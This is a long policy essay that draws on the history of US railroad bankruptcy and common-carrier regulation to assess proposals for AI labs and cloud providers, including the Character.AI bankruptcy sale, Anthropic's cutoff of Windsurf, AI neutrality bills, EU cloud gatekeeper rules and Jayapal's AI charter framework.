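Ramzanali (2026) thinks in *After the AI Crash* that specialist cloud companies and the special-purpose vehicles that own data centers could go bankrupt, and that courts might auction their property at steep discounts. A buyer of used chips needs power, cooling and skilled staff, and Princeton CITP points out that most companies that have these would be selling old chips themselves.

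The hyperscalers would then be the most likely buyers. If they bought half of the AI compute they do not already own, their share would rise from 71% to more than 85%. The railroad failures of 1893 also led to concentration, but only after bankers spent years reorganizing companies and buying shares. An AI company with enough cash could simply buy a competitor's data centers.

The hyperscalers might not have the cash to bid, since they are already spending more than their businesses bring in and could owe money on guarantees like Meta's. If they did bid, competition law might not stop them, because American merger rules can allow a company to buy a failing competitor when no other buyer would harm competition less.

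Ramzanali wants the government to buy some of these data centers and turn them into a public cloud, perhaps run by the national laboratories. The purchase might be cheap, but the government would have to replace the computing equipment within a decade, at about $5.6 billion for a 200-megawatt campus. The building and the power connection would be better value.

### The special rules for failing railroads

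An ordinary American bankruptcy is mainly about paying creditors. Railroads have special rules because closing a line hurts the towns that depend on it. Congress replaced the old receiverships with a railroad bankruptcy law in 1933, and a later version is now part of the Bankruptcy Code.

In most corporate bankruptcies the existing managers stay in charge, but a bankrupt railroad must have a trustee, chosen from a list that the Secretary of Transportation provides. The trustee and the judge have to consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders when they decide whether to abandon a line or approve a reorganization plan. If several plans qualify, the judge must choose the one most likely to maintain adequate service. If the judge has not approved a plan after five years, the court must order the railroad to shut down and sell its property.

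These rules cannot make a railroad lose money forever, because the Supreme Court held in 1920, in *Brooks-Scanlon Co. v. Railroad Commission*, that a state could not force a company to keep running a railroad at a loss. Keeping an unprofitable line open therefore usually takes public money.

The federal regulator can also order another railroad to run a failed line for several months. The Rock Island, a Midwestern railroad, went bankrupt in 1975 and stopped running during a strike in 1979. The ICC directed the Kansas City Terminal Railway, which several railroads owned, to operate the Rock Island until March 1980, and the federal government covered the losses. Shippers gained about six months to make other arrangements, and other railroads bought much of the track.

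Penn Central, formed by the 1968 merger of the Pennsylvania Railroad and the New York Central, was a much bigger problem when it went bankrupt in June 1970. Its trustees never found a plan that would pay its creditors and keep the trains running. Congress passed a law in 1973 that set up a public body to decide which lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt northeastern railroads were worth saving. Conrail, a new federally funded company, took over those lines on April 1, 1976.

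Conrail kept losing money until Congress loosened price regulation and let it drop unprofitable lines and commuter trains. The rescue kept freight moving across the Northeast, but the government put in about $7 billion and sold the company in 1987 for less than $2 billion. In 1999 two competitors, CSX and Norfolk Southern, divided most of it between them.

### Character.AI's users and a failing frontier lab

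AI companies have no such rules, and the 2026 bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service whose users chat with artificial characters, shows what happens without them. The company filed in Delaware on October 12 and asked to sell substantially all its assets free of existing claims. Its assets included users' private chats. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the auction for December 1, only 50 days after the filing. Earlier in the year, the company had settled lawsuits accusing its chatbots of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide.

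The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how Character.AI could sell user data. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). This was a strong argument because the Bankruptcy Code requires an ombudsman only when a sale would break the company's own policy. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not insist.

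The bankrupt chatbot startup Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the first bidder for its app and user data, and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale, citing 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

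Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would keep running, users' chats would move with it, and the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

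The terms protect users better than the first proposals did, but bankruptcy law required almost none of these protections. The service survived because a bidder wanted to run it, and the protection for children came from the contract. A public-interest test like the one for railroads would let a judge turn down the highest bid if the buyer planned to close the service or misuse the chats. Congress could also require an ombudsman whenever a bankrupt company sells private conversations, even if its privacy policy allows the sale.

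A frontier lab has far more customers, including businesses that run their products on its models. If a lab failed, an order like the Rock Island's could require a cloud company to keep those models running for a few months while customers moved elsewhere, and the government would not need to create a company like Conrail. This might not cost much, because OpenAI used only about half its compute in 2025 to answer users. A failed lab that stopped training new models could cut its costs sharply and still charge for answers. Many customers would need only a few weeks to switch, though those with deeply integrated systems would need longer.

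The weights are harder to handle than a locomotive, because a thief could copy them in secret. A trustee would have to keep them on secure machines and check every bidder before showing them anything. The trustee would also have to work quickly, because a leading model loses nearly all its market share in one year. Penn Central's lines spent almost six years in bankruptcy before Conrail took them over. Disney's license suggests that a court could sell copies of a model to several companies instead of handing everything to one hyperscaler, an option that railroads never had. Each extra copy would also need guarding, so this option suits ordinary models better than dangerous ones.

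Someone also has to pay the staff who guard the weights and watch for misuse. They bring in no revenue, so a company short of cash has a reason to let them go. Character.AI said its buyer was committed to high safety standards but did not name any staff or budget for this. A law for frontier labs could rank those salaries ahead of the old debts, as courts did with the money that receivers borrowed to repair railroad bridges. Lenders would then bear the loss if the lab's assets sold for too little to cover both, so they would have a reason to ask about the cost of these staff before lending.

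## The Interstate Commerce Act and the duty to serve all shippers equally

Bankruptcy courts kept trains running after a railroad failed, but most shippers' complaints were about solvent railroads, which charged some towns more than others and paid secret rebates to their biggest customers. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which made railroads the first federally regulated industry and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to oversee them. The Act built on a much older rule that a business carrying goods for the public must accept all customers. Some lawyers now want to extend that rule to AI models and cloud computing.

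### The common carrier

A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone who makes a reasonable request, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. English judges developed the idea in cases about ferrymen, innkeepers and wagon drivers. Ray's *Off the Rails*, a history of the doctrine, starts with a ferryman who overloaded his boat in 1348 and drowned a customer's mare. Under the older rules, the royal courts could not have helped the owner, because there was no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force. The judges held the ferryman liable anyway, because he had taken on the job and done it badly.

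Later judges reasoned that anyone who offered a service to the public had promised in advance to do it with care. Carriers and innkeepers also had to accept whoever came. In 1694 an English court held a carrier liable for refusing to take a customer's goods. Similar duties once covered tailors and surgeons, but those duties faded as ordinary negligence law grew. Judges kept the stricter rules for carriers and innkeepers because a traveler far from home, or a merchant who has handed over his goods, is easy to exploit.

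Courts also imposed duties on railroads because the companies had used eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use. In 1831 a New York court said that a railroad with this power would be liable if it refused a passenger without a reasonable excuse, even though its charter mentioned no such duty. In 1874 a New Jersey court ruled against the Pennsylvania Railroad for giving some shippers better rates, because a company that held a public privilege had to treat the public impartially. According to Ray, a railroad that was built entirely on its owner's land and carried freight only under individual bargains would have owed neither duty.

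The common law helped only shippers who were willing to sue. A miller who suspected that his competitor was getting a rebate had to find evidence of a secret payment and win in court. And some judges required only that each customer's price be reasonable, which left a railroad free to charge the competitor less.

### Publicity in Massachusetts, price lists in Illinois

Massachusetts set up a railroad commission in 1869, and Charles Francis Adams Jr. led it for many years. The commission could collect accounts, investigate complaints and publish recommendations, but it could not order a railroad to change its rates. Adams counted on railroads to correct an abuse rather than defend it in public. *Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor 2024), a history of American rate regulation, points out that the Massachusetts legislature kept the power to revise fares, so a railroad that ignored the commission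 risked having them changed by law.

Midwestern farmers wanted commissions that did more than publicize railroads' conduct. Many belonged to the Grange, an association that campaigned against high charges for hauling and storing grain. Illinois created a commission in 1871 that could inspect a railroad's books, compel witnesses to testify, prosecute offenders and issue schedules of "just and reasonable" rates. Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin soon followed. The president of the Milwaukee and St. Paul railroad told Wisconsin's governor that the company would disregard the state's rates. By 1887, 25 of the 38 states had railroad commissions.

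Illinois also capped what Chicago grain warehouses could charge, at two cents a bushel for the first month. Nine firms controlled the city's 14 large warehouses and agreed on prices each year. One of them, Munn and Scott, argued that the cap took its property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap 7 to 2 in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on a seventeenth-century English judge, Lord Hale, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer wholly private. Nearly all the grain moving east through Chicago had to pass through these warehouses, so Waite thought their owners had as public a role as a ferryman or a carrier. He wrote that voters who thought a legislature had set prices too low should turn to the polls, not the courts. The Court upheld state limits on railroad rates at the same time.

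Justice Stephen Field dissented. He wrote that by Waite's reasoning a legislature could set the rent of every house in the state, since the public has an interest in houses too. He argued that the ferries and bridges governments had regulated in the past held some special privilege from the government, while the warehouses had none.

Ray agrees with much of this and thinks *Munn* misdirected the whole doctrine. One of Waite's own precedents partly supports the critics. In 1810 an English court limited a London dock company's charges for storing imported wine, but the company owed its monopoly partly to an Act of Parliament. Still, the judge said that a "virtual monopoly" was enough, which is closer to Waite's view. The dispute made little difference to railroads, because nearly all of them had used public power to get their land, but it matters a great deal for a business that became dominant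 without such help.

The states won in court, but legislatures repealed most of the Midwestern rate laws by the late 1870s, according to *Munn v. State of Illinois*, a textbook edition of the case by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. In 1886 the justices also began to insist that rates leave railroads a fair return. Maggor gives more weight to the powers that states kept, since the Court never overturned *Munn* and the number of commissions kept growing.

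The states lost control of rates on interstate rail trips in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886). The Wabash railroad had charged one customer $39 to send a 26,000-pound carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it charged another $65 for an equal carload from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York on the same route. Illinois law prohibited charging as much for a shorter trip as for a longer one. The Court held that Illinois could apply this law to a trip within the state, such as one from Cairo to Chicago, but not to any part of a trip to New York. Only Congress could regulate commerce between states, and it had not yet done so.

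### Cheap local freight as industrial policy

Historians often describe the state rate laws as a fight between farmers and railroads over who paid for transport. Maggor argues that the laws were also industrial policy, a deliberate effort to change what a region produces. Western farmers wanted factories nearby, whose workers would buy their food, instead of selling grain and buying everything else from the East forever.

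S. J. Loughran, a machinist and newspaperman from Des Moines, told a Senate committee in 1886 that railroad rates were holding back manufacturing in his city. Des Moines had fuel, water power and farmers who needed plows, he said, but manufacturers in states farther east could ship goods to almost any point in Iowa for less than Des Moines firms paid to ship them across the state. An Iowa farmer told the same committee that high charges on coal and timber moving within the state hurt more than the cost of sending grain east.

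State governments had used transport prices to favor local goods before. In 1841 Ohio, which owned its canals, raised the toll on New York salt to between two and four times the toll on Ohio salt. By 1847 the salt coming in through Cleveland had fallen from 109,000 barrels to 36,000. Maggor thinks the railroad laws served the same purpose less directly. Forcing down local rates would push railroads to earn more on long journeys, which would make eastern goods more expensive.

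The last step is doubtful, because cutting local rates did not reduce the competition that kept long-distance rates low. A railroad that lost local income would have wanted to charge more for long hauls, but it usually could not unless its competitors did too. A rule that tied the two rates together, such as the Illinois ban on charging more for a short haul than a long one, had a better chance of working.

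Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025), a shorter version of Maggor's argument, reports that Midwestern manufacturing jobs rose from about 125,000 in 1860 to more than 2.2 million in 1920, or from 11% to 25% of the national total. The Midwest also had coal, iron ore, the Great Lakes and a fast-growing population, so these figures do not show how much rate control contributed. Maggor gives stronger evidence of what the western campaigners wanted than of what their laws achieved.

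### What the Act of 1887 required

After *Wabash*, only Congress could regulate interstate rail rates. The Act it passed in February 1887 covered railroads carrying goods or passengers between states, and its main rules are in the first six sections.

Section 1 required every charge to be "reasonable and just" but did not say how to determine that. Section 2 barred railroads from using a special rate, rebate or "other device" to charge one customer more or less than another for a similar service at the same time. Section 3 was broader and banned any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, company, town or type of freight. A railroad that gave one mill enough cars at harvest time and left another waiting could violate Section 3 even if both paid the same rate.

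Section 3 also required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but it expressly did not require them to let another railroad use their tracks or terminals.

Section 5 banned the pools that railroads had formed to avoid rate wars, and made each day a pool operated a separate offense. Section 6 required railroads to print their rates in large type, keep copies at every station and file them with the ICC. They had to give ten days' notice of an increase but could cut a rate at once. Charging anything other than the published rate was illegal.

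The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that these rules worked against each other. Without pools, railroads were more likely to compete for traffic, but the bans on rebates and preferences took away their usual ways of competing. Published rates protected small shippers, who could see what others were supposed to pay, but also let each railroad check whether its competitors were keeping to an agreed price.

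The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had five members, no more than three from one party, and none could own railroad shares or bonds. It could demand a railroad's books and hear complaints from any shipper or town. A shipper could complain to the ICC or sue in federal court for damages and lawyers' fees, but not both. Anyone who willfully broke the Act faced a fine of up to $5,000 for each offense. But if a railroad ignored an ICC order, the commission had to ask a court to enforce it, and judges often heard the whole case again.

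### The long haul and the short haul

Section 4 addressed the practice at issue in the Wabash case. A railroad could not charge more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction, if the circumstances were "substantially similar." It could still charge the same for both, so shippers in the nearer town might pay much more per mile. The ICC could grant exceptions.

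Suppose Section 4 had applied to the carloads from Gilman and Peoria. Suppose each carload costs the railroad $30 to carry, Gilman sends 100 a month, and Peoria's shippers will use another railroad if their price rises above $39. The railroad can charge $39 at both towns, or charge $65 at both and lose Peoria's shippers. The table shows its monthly earnings above the cost of carrying the freight.

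| Prices | If Peoria sends 100 carloads | If Peoria sends 500 carloads |
|---|---|---|
| $39 at Peoria, $65 at Gilman (now illegal) | $4,400 | $8,000 |
| $39 at both | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| $65 at both, with no Peoria traffic | $3,500 | $3,500 |

If Peoria sends 500 carloads, the railroad earns the most by cutting Gilman's price to $39, as the farmers hoped. If Peoria sends only 100, the railroad earns more by giving up Peoria. Gilman then pays $65 as before, and Peoria has one fewer railroad competing for its freight. Hadley, the economist who defended unequal rates in 1885, had warned of this kind of result.

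If every competing railroad serving Peoria also passed through towns like Gilman, the rule would give them all a reason to charge Peoria more. It could therefore raise prices in cities, bring little relief to small towns, and increase the railroads' earnings.

### Two defeats in 1897 and the Elkins Act

The Supreme Court took away much of the ICC's power in 1897. In May, in a case about freight from Cincinnati and Chicago to the South, it ruled that the ICC could declare an old rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. A shipper could spend years proving that 50 cents was too much, and the railroad could then charge 49 cents.

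In November the Court decided *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway*. Freight from the Northeast to Montgomery, Alabama, passed through Troy, about 50 miles earlier on the line, yet shipping to Troy cost more. The ICC had ordered the railroad to stop charging more for Troy. The Court sided with the railroad, ruling that circumstances in the two places were not "substantially similar" because several carriers competed for Montgomery's traffic. But competition at the farther point was nearly always why a railroad charged less there, so the exception covered most of the cases that Congress had written Section 4 to prevent. Justice Harlan, dissenting, wrote that such rulings went far toward making the ICC useless. Congress removed the phrase from the law in 1910, four years after it first gave the ICC power to set maximum rates.

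Rebates had also survived the 1887 Act. Section 10 punished a railroad corporation's officers and agents but not the corporation, so prosecutors had to convict individuals, usually with testimony from their colleagues or from shippers who had received the rebates.

The Elkins Act of 1903 made railroad companies responsible for what their agents did, and it made shippers who knowingly took rebates as guilty as the railroads that paid them. It also made any departure from the published rate an offense, with a fine of $1,000 to $20,000, so prosecutors no longer had to find another customer who had paid more for a similar shipment.

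The best-known case under the new law involved Standard Oil, which had shipped oil from Indiana to Illinois at 6 cents per 100 pounds when the published rate was 18 cents. In 1907 a judge fined the company the $20,000 maximum for each of 1,462 carloads, for a total of $29.24 million. An appeals court threw out the fine the next year, but the case showed large shippers that a rebate could cost them far more than it saved.

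Railroads wanted the Elkins Act because none of them could safely stop paying rebates unless the others did too. A lawyer for the Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft the bill.

### Whom did the Act serve?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroads were the most important supporters of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. Their pools kept collapsing, so railroad managers turned to the government to hold prices up. Kolko drew on their letters and testimony, including that of a Pennsylvania Railroad vice president who told Congress in 1884 that most railroads would be delighted if a commission set rates that guaranteed them a 6% dividend.

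The Act that Congress passed in 1887 did not guarantee the dividend that railroad managers had asked for, and it banned pools, which many of them most wanted to make legal. The House had backed a bill by John Reagan of Texas that outlawed pools, prohibited charging more for short hauls than for long ones, and left enforcement to the courts. The Senate had preferred a bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois that created a commission with more discretion. The final Act combined Reagan's bans with Cullom's commission, but softened the short-haul rule with a phrase that the Supreme Court later used against it.

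Shippers had also pushed for the law. The historian Lee Benson, in *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955), put at the center of the campaign New York merchants who believed railroads were sending trade to rival ports such as Baltimore. The Senate committee's 1886 report, quoted in Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, said the aim was to control "the steady growth and extending influence of corporate power." But it also defended cheaper long hauls, so western farmers did not get everything they wanted from the committee either. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* adds that Congress was unsure what effect the law would have.

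Price evidence gives some support to both sides. In *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), the economist Paul MacAvoy studied grain moving from Chicago to the East. Published rates did not include secret discounts, so he compared grain prices in Chicago and New York. If railroads were secretly discounting, the price gap would be smaller than the published freight rate. He found that for several years after 1887 railroads kept more closely to their published rates, and that long-distance shippers paid more as a result. The railroads' rate agreements weakened again after the court rulings of the 1890s.

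Railroads nationwide earned an average of 0.94 cents per ton of freight per mile in 1890 and 0.73 cents in 1900, a fall of more than a fifth, while general wholesale prices were about the same in both years. This is evidence against the idea that regulation let railroads as a whole raise their prices. It does not prove that any given shipper got a better deal, because some of the fall came from a shift toward bulky freight on long routes, which paid less per mile.

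Kolko's account therefore fits the Elkins Act much better than the Act of 1887. Railroads benefited from parts of the earlier law and later learned to use it, but it also served merchants, farmers and legislators who wanted to restrain them.

### Competitors who needed the railroad

The duty to serve everyone protected farmers and merchants, who wanted their goods carried. It was much less clear what a railroad owed to a company that needed its trains or bridges to compete with it.

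Express companies carried money, parcels and other valuables in railroad passenger trains, with their own guards on board. In the early 1880s several railroads ended their contracts with established express companies to do the work themselves or give it to another firm. Lower federal courts ordered the railroads to keep carrying the express companies on equal terms, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those orders in the Express Cases of March 1886. It held that a railroad had to provide the public with a reasonable express service, but that only a statute could require it to open its trains to every company that wanted to sell one. The Act of 1887 did not require this, and Section 3 left each railroad in control of its tracks and terminals.

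Equal freight rates also fail to protect a competitor when the railroad is in the same business, as Pennsylvania's coal-owning railroads were. Suppose coal costs $2.50 a ton to mine and sells for $5 in New York, and the railroad spends $1 a ton to carry it. If the railroad charges everyone $2.50 for freight, an independent mine earns nothing. The railroad's own mine also earns nothing on paper, but the railroad makes $1.50 on every ton, whoever mined it. It can keep charging this rate until the independent owner sells out, without breaking any rule on rebates or preference.

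Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause, part of the Hepburn Act. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry goods between states if it had made or mined them, or owned them in whole or in part. The ban exempted timber and anything the railroad needed for its own use. This was an early form of structural separation, which bars a company from owning both infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. A regulator no longer had to decide whether a $2.50 freight rate was fair, because the railroad had no mine to favor.

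In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the clause by ruling that a railroad could carry coal from a separate company whose shares it owned, as long as that company was not just the railroad under another name. Railroads moved their mines into subsidiaries and kept hauling the coal. The government spent years in court trying to show that particular subsidiaries were shams, and the justices did not order the Reading's railroad and coal businesses to separate until 1920. A ban on ownership is simpler to apply than a fair-price rule only if it also covers shares held through other companies.

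The Supreme Court went furthest toward opening shared facilities in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). About two dozen railroads met at St. Louis, but none ran through the city on its own track. A company formed in 1889 under the financier Jay Gould had bought both railroad bridges over the Mississippi, the main ferry and the yards that connected them. By the time of the lawsuit, 14 railroads owned the company. Another railroad could join only if every owner agreed, and there was no other practical way to cross the river.

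The government asked the Court to break the company up. The justices thought one well-run terminal served the city better than several, as long as no group of railroads could use it against the others. They ordered the owners to admit any other railroad that wished to join on equal terms, and to let railroads that did not want to join use the terminal at a reasonable charge. If the owners did not produce a plan that met these conditions, the lower court was to break up the combination.

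The Terminal case had a narrower reach because it rested on the Sherman Antitrust Act, not the law of common carriers. The justices could condemn the owners because competing railroads had combined to buy every crossing. A single railroad that had built the only bridge with its own money would have been harder to challenge, and under Section 3 it could still keep other railroads' trains off its tracks. Even at St. Louis, the Court left the railroads, the lower court and the ICC to decide what charge for crossing the river was "reasonable."

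## Equal-access rules for AI models and cloud computing

In early June 2025 the frontier lab Anthropic stopped selling most of its Claude models directly to Windsurf, a startup whose customers used Claude to write software. Like the express companies that lost their place on railroad trains in the 1880s, Windsurf depended on a supplier that no statute required to serve it. Several proposals would create such a requirement for AI models and the cloud services that run them.

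### Why Anthropic cut off Windsurf

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). The agent's default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude that Windsurf had adjusted. That month OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal.

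Anthropic released its Claude 4 models later in May. American Bazaar (2025) reported that Windsurf did not get direct access to them at launch, while competing tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. Anthropic then withdrew Windsurf's direct access to the older models too. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of losing "nearly all of our first-party capacity" with less than five days' notice. Users could still buy their own access from Anthropic and connect it to Windsurf, but some left for competitors.

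A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving its capacity for "sustainable partnerships." Two days after the news broke, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic was working to relieve with new capacity from Amazon. Ramzanali and Rajan add another possible motive, which is that Windsurf was a competitor as well as a customer because Anthropic had launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February.

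The pending sale to OpenAI best explains why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. A shortage was a reason to ration Claude but not to single out Windsurf. Competition with Claude Code doesn't explain the choice either, because Cursor competed just as directly. The OpenAI deal then collapsed. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and license its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. By November, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude.

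### A neutrality rule for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote a sample bill for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. The bill would apply to anyone who offers a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other products can build on. It sets no minimum company size, so it would cover a ten-person startup as well as OpenAI.

The main rule bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, reliability, usage limits and model versions. The wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers telephone companies and took much of its language from the Interstate Commerce Act. A lab could still charge more for faster service, but it would have to treat customers who bought the same level of service the same way, as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*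 explains.

Most of the bill's rules have a railroad ancestor.

| Proposed rule for model providers | Railroad ancestor | What a lab could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar prices for similar customers | Section 2 of the 1887 Act, against rebates | Give a private discount to a startup it has invested in |
| Equal access, speed and reliability | Section 3, against undue preference | Slow down answers to a competing coding tool |
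| No favoring affiliates when computing is scarce | ICC rules on sharing out coal cars | Serve its partners first during a shortage |
| Public prices and service policies | Section 6, on published rates | Keep its grounds for refusing service secret |
| No fees for switching models or using several | Section 3, on exchanging traffic with connecting lines | Charge a customer for adding a competitor's model |
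| No using a customer's private data to compete with it | A 1910 ban on disclosing a shipper's business to others | Copy a popular app from its usage records |
| No forced bundles | *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958) | Sell its model only with its office software |

In the Northern Pacific case, the Supreme Court held that the railroad broke the antitrust laws by selling and leasing land on condition that the occupants ship their goods on its line.

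The bill is weaker than the railroad laws in two ways. A railroad had to charge its published rate and nothing else, while a lab would only have to post its prices. A common carrier also had a duty to serve, but the bill only bans discrimination among customers, so a lab could withdraw a model from all customers without breaking it.

Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have prevented the Windsurf cutoff, but this depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as Cursor. The short-haul rule of 1887 failed because of a similar phrase. The bill expressly covers customers that a lab owns or has invested in but does not mention customers that a competitor is buying, an omission that one more sentence would fix.

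Equal-access rules are harder to apply during shortages. When railroads had too few cars for the coal mines on their lines, they gave each mine a share based on its capacity. The Illinois Central did not count the cars that carried its own locomotive fuel against each mine's share, which favored the mines that supplied the fuel. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railroad to count those cars, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

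A lab could favor itself in the same way when it allocates computing capacity. Suppose it can answer 100 million requests a day, but its own coding tool needs 50 million and independent tools need 75 million. Dividing capacity in proportion to demand would give each tool 80% of what it needs. If the lab fills its own needs first, the independent tools get only 50 million, or two thirds of what they need. To prevent this, a neutrality rule would have to include the lab's own tool when dividing capacity, as the ICC counted the fuel cars.

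The bill leaves open who would enforce it. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits. They prefer a statute to an FTC rule, which companies would challenge in court, and to antitrust suits, which would deal with one lab at a time.

How quickly an agency can act matters more than which agency it is. Windsurf was sold about six weeks after it lost access to Claude, while shippers who complained to the ICC could wait years. An enforcer would therefore need the power to make a lab continue service during an investigation. A minimum notice period would be simpler. In 1887 Congress required railroads to give ten days' notice of a rate increase, and a software company that has built its product around one model would need longer, perhaps 90 days.

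### Equal treatment in the cloud

Labs and other AI companies are customers of the cloud companies, several of which sell competing models. Ramzanali and Rajan report that an FTC investigation found one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve its partner, a large model developer.

Ramzanali, in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, proposes neutrality rules that would ban common practices among cloud providers, including favoring affiliated applications, bundling unrelated products and copying customers' tools. He would also ban egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out. Suppose a company stores 2 million gigabytes with a provider that charges an egress fee of 5 cents a gigabyte. Moving the data out would cost $100,000, in addition to the cost of rewriting any software.

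His proposed ban on committed-spend discounts, which customers get for promising to spend a certain amount, is harder to justify. They resemble the rebates railroads gave large shippers, but they may partly reflect real savings, because a provider that knows its sales three years ahead can plan its data centers better. A rule closer to Section 2 would let providers offer these discounts if every customer who made the same promise got the same price.

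Ramzanali also wants providers to transfer data promptly and for free, and to use open standards so that customers can run their software on several clouds. Congress did something similar for telephones in 1996, when it let customers keep their numbers after changing companies.

The European Union has gone further than the United States. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. They are the first cloud services the Act covers. Normally a platform meets the Act's test partly by having 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that clouds sell mainly to companies, which makes their individual users hard to count. The Commission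 therefore had to investigate each company, which took more than a year.

The European Commission concluded that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services had held leading positions for nearly two decades, that their proprietary features made it hard for businesses to leave, and that investment in AI was strengthening their position (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The companies have six months to comply with the Act and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue.

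Few of the Act's rules suit cloud computing, but Kirkwood identifies two that do. One bars a gatekeeper from making it harder for users to switch between the software services on its platform, and the other requires it to let users move their data out continuously and in real time. The Act's closest equivalent to a common carrier's duty is an obligation to offer businesses fair and non-discriminatory terms. That obligation covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so it would not stop Azure from giving a partner priority access to its chips. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act needs changes for the cloud and has decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

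A separate EU law, the Data Act, has covered cloud providers of every size since September 2025. As adopted, it lets a customer leave on two months' notice or less and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, it bans switching charges, including fees for transferring data out.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished a cloud inquiry in July 2025 and concluded that competition was not working well. It criticized egress fees and Microsoft's practice of charging more for its software when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud. Microsoft's cloud competitors have to buy its software, much as independent coal mines had to pay high freight rates to railroads that owned competing mines. The inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would allow it to write conduct rules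 for each company.

### Splitting models from data centers

Ramzanali thinks the most efficient remedy would be to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. A company could then own the computing infrastructure or the models and software that run on it, but not both. He cites the separation of railroads from coal mines as a precedent. He adds that some investors think the cloud businesses would be worth more on their own.

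Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, wants to make this separation a condition of doing business. Her National AI Charter Act, published on October 1, 2026, is a framework and not yet a bill. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and the rest would need it from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

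Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a charter that would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered AI companies could not run search engines or social networks, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. The framework would also ban shared directors, cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundles. Jayapal wants to keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses."

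In a December 1 interview, Rep. Jayapal said AWS would have to sell either its cloud or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Google would have to give up both its data centers and its search engine to keep its DeepMind lab. Google and Amazon would probably also have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

Such a ban on cross-ownership closes the gap that let railroads keep their mines through subsidiaries. But a company can control a data center without owning it, as Meta does at Hyperion. The framework does not define "AI company" or specify whether a long lease counts as ownership.

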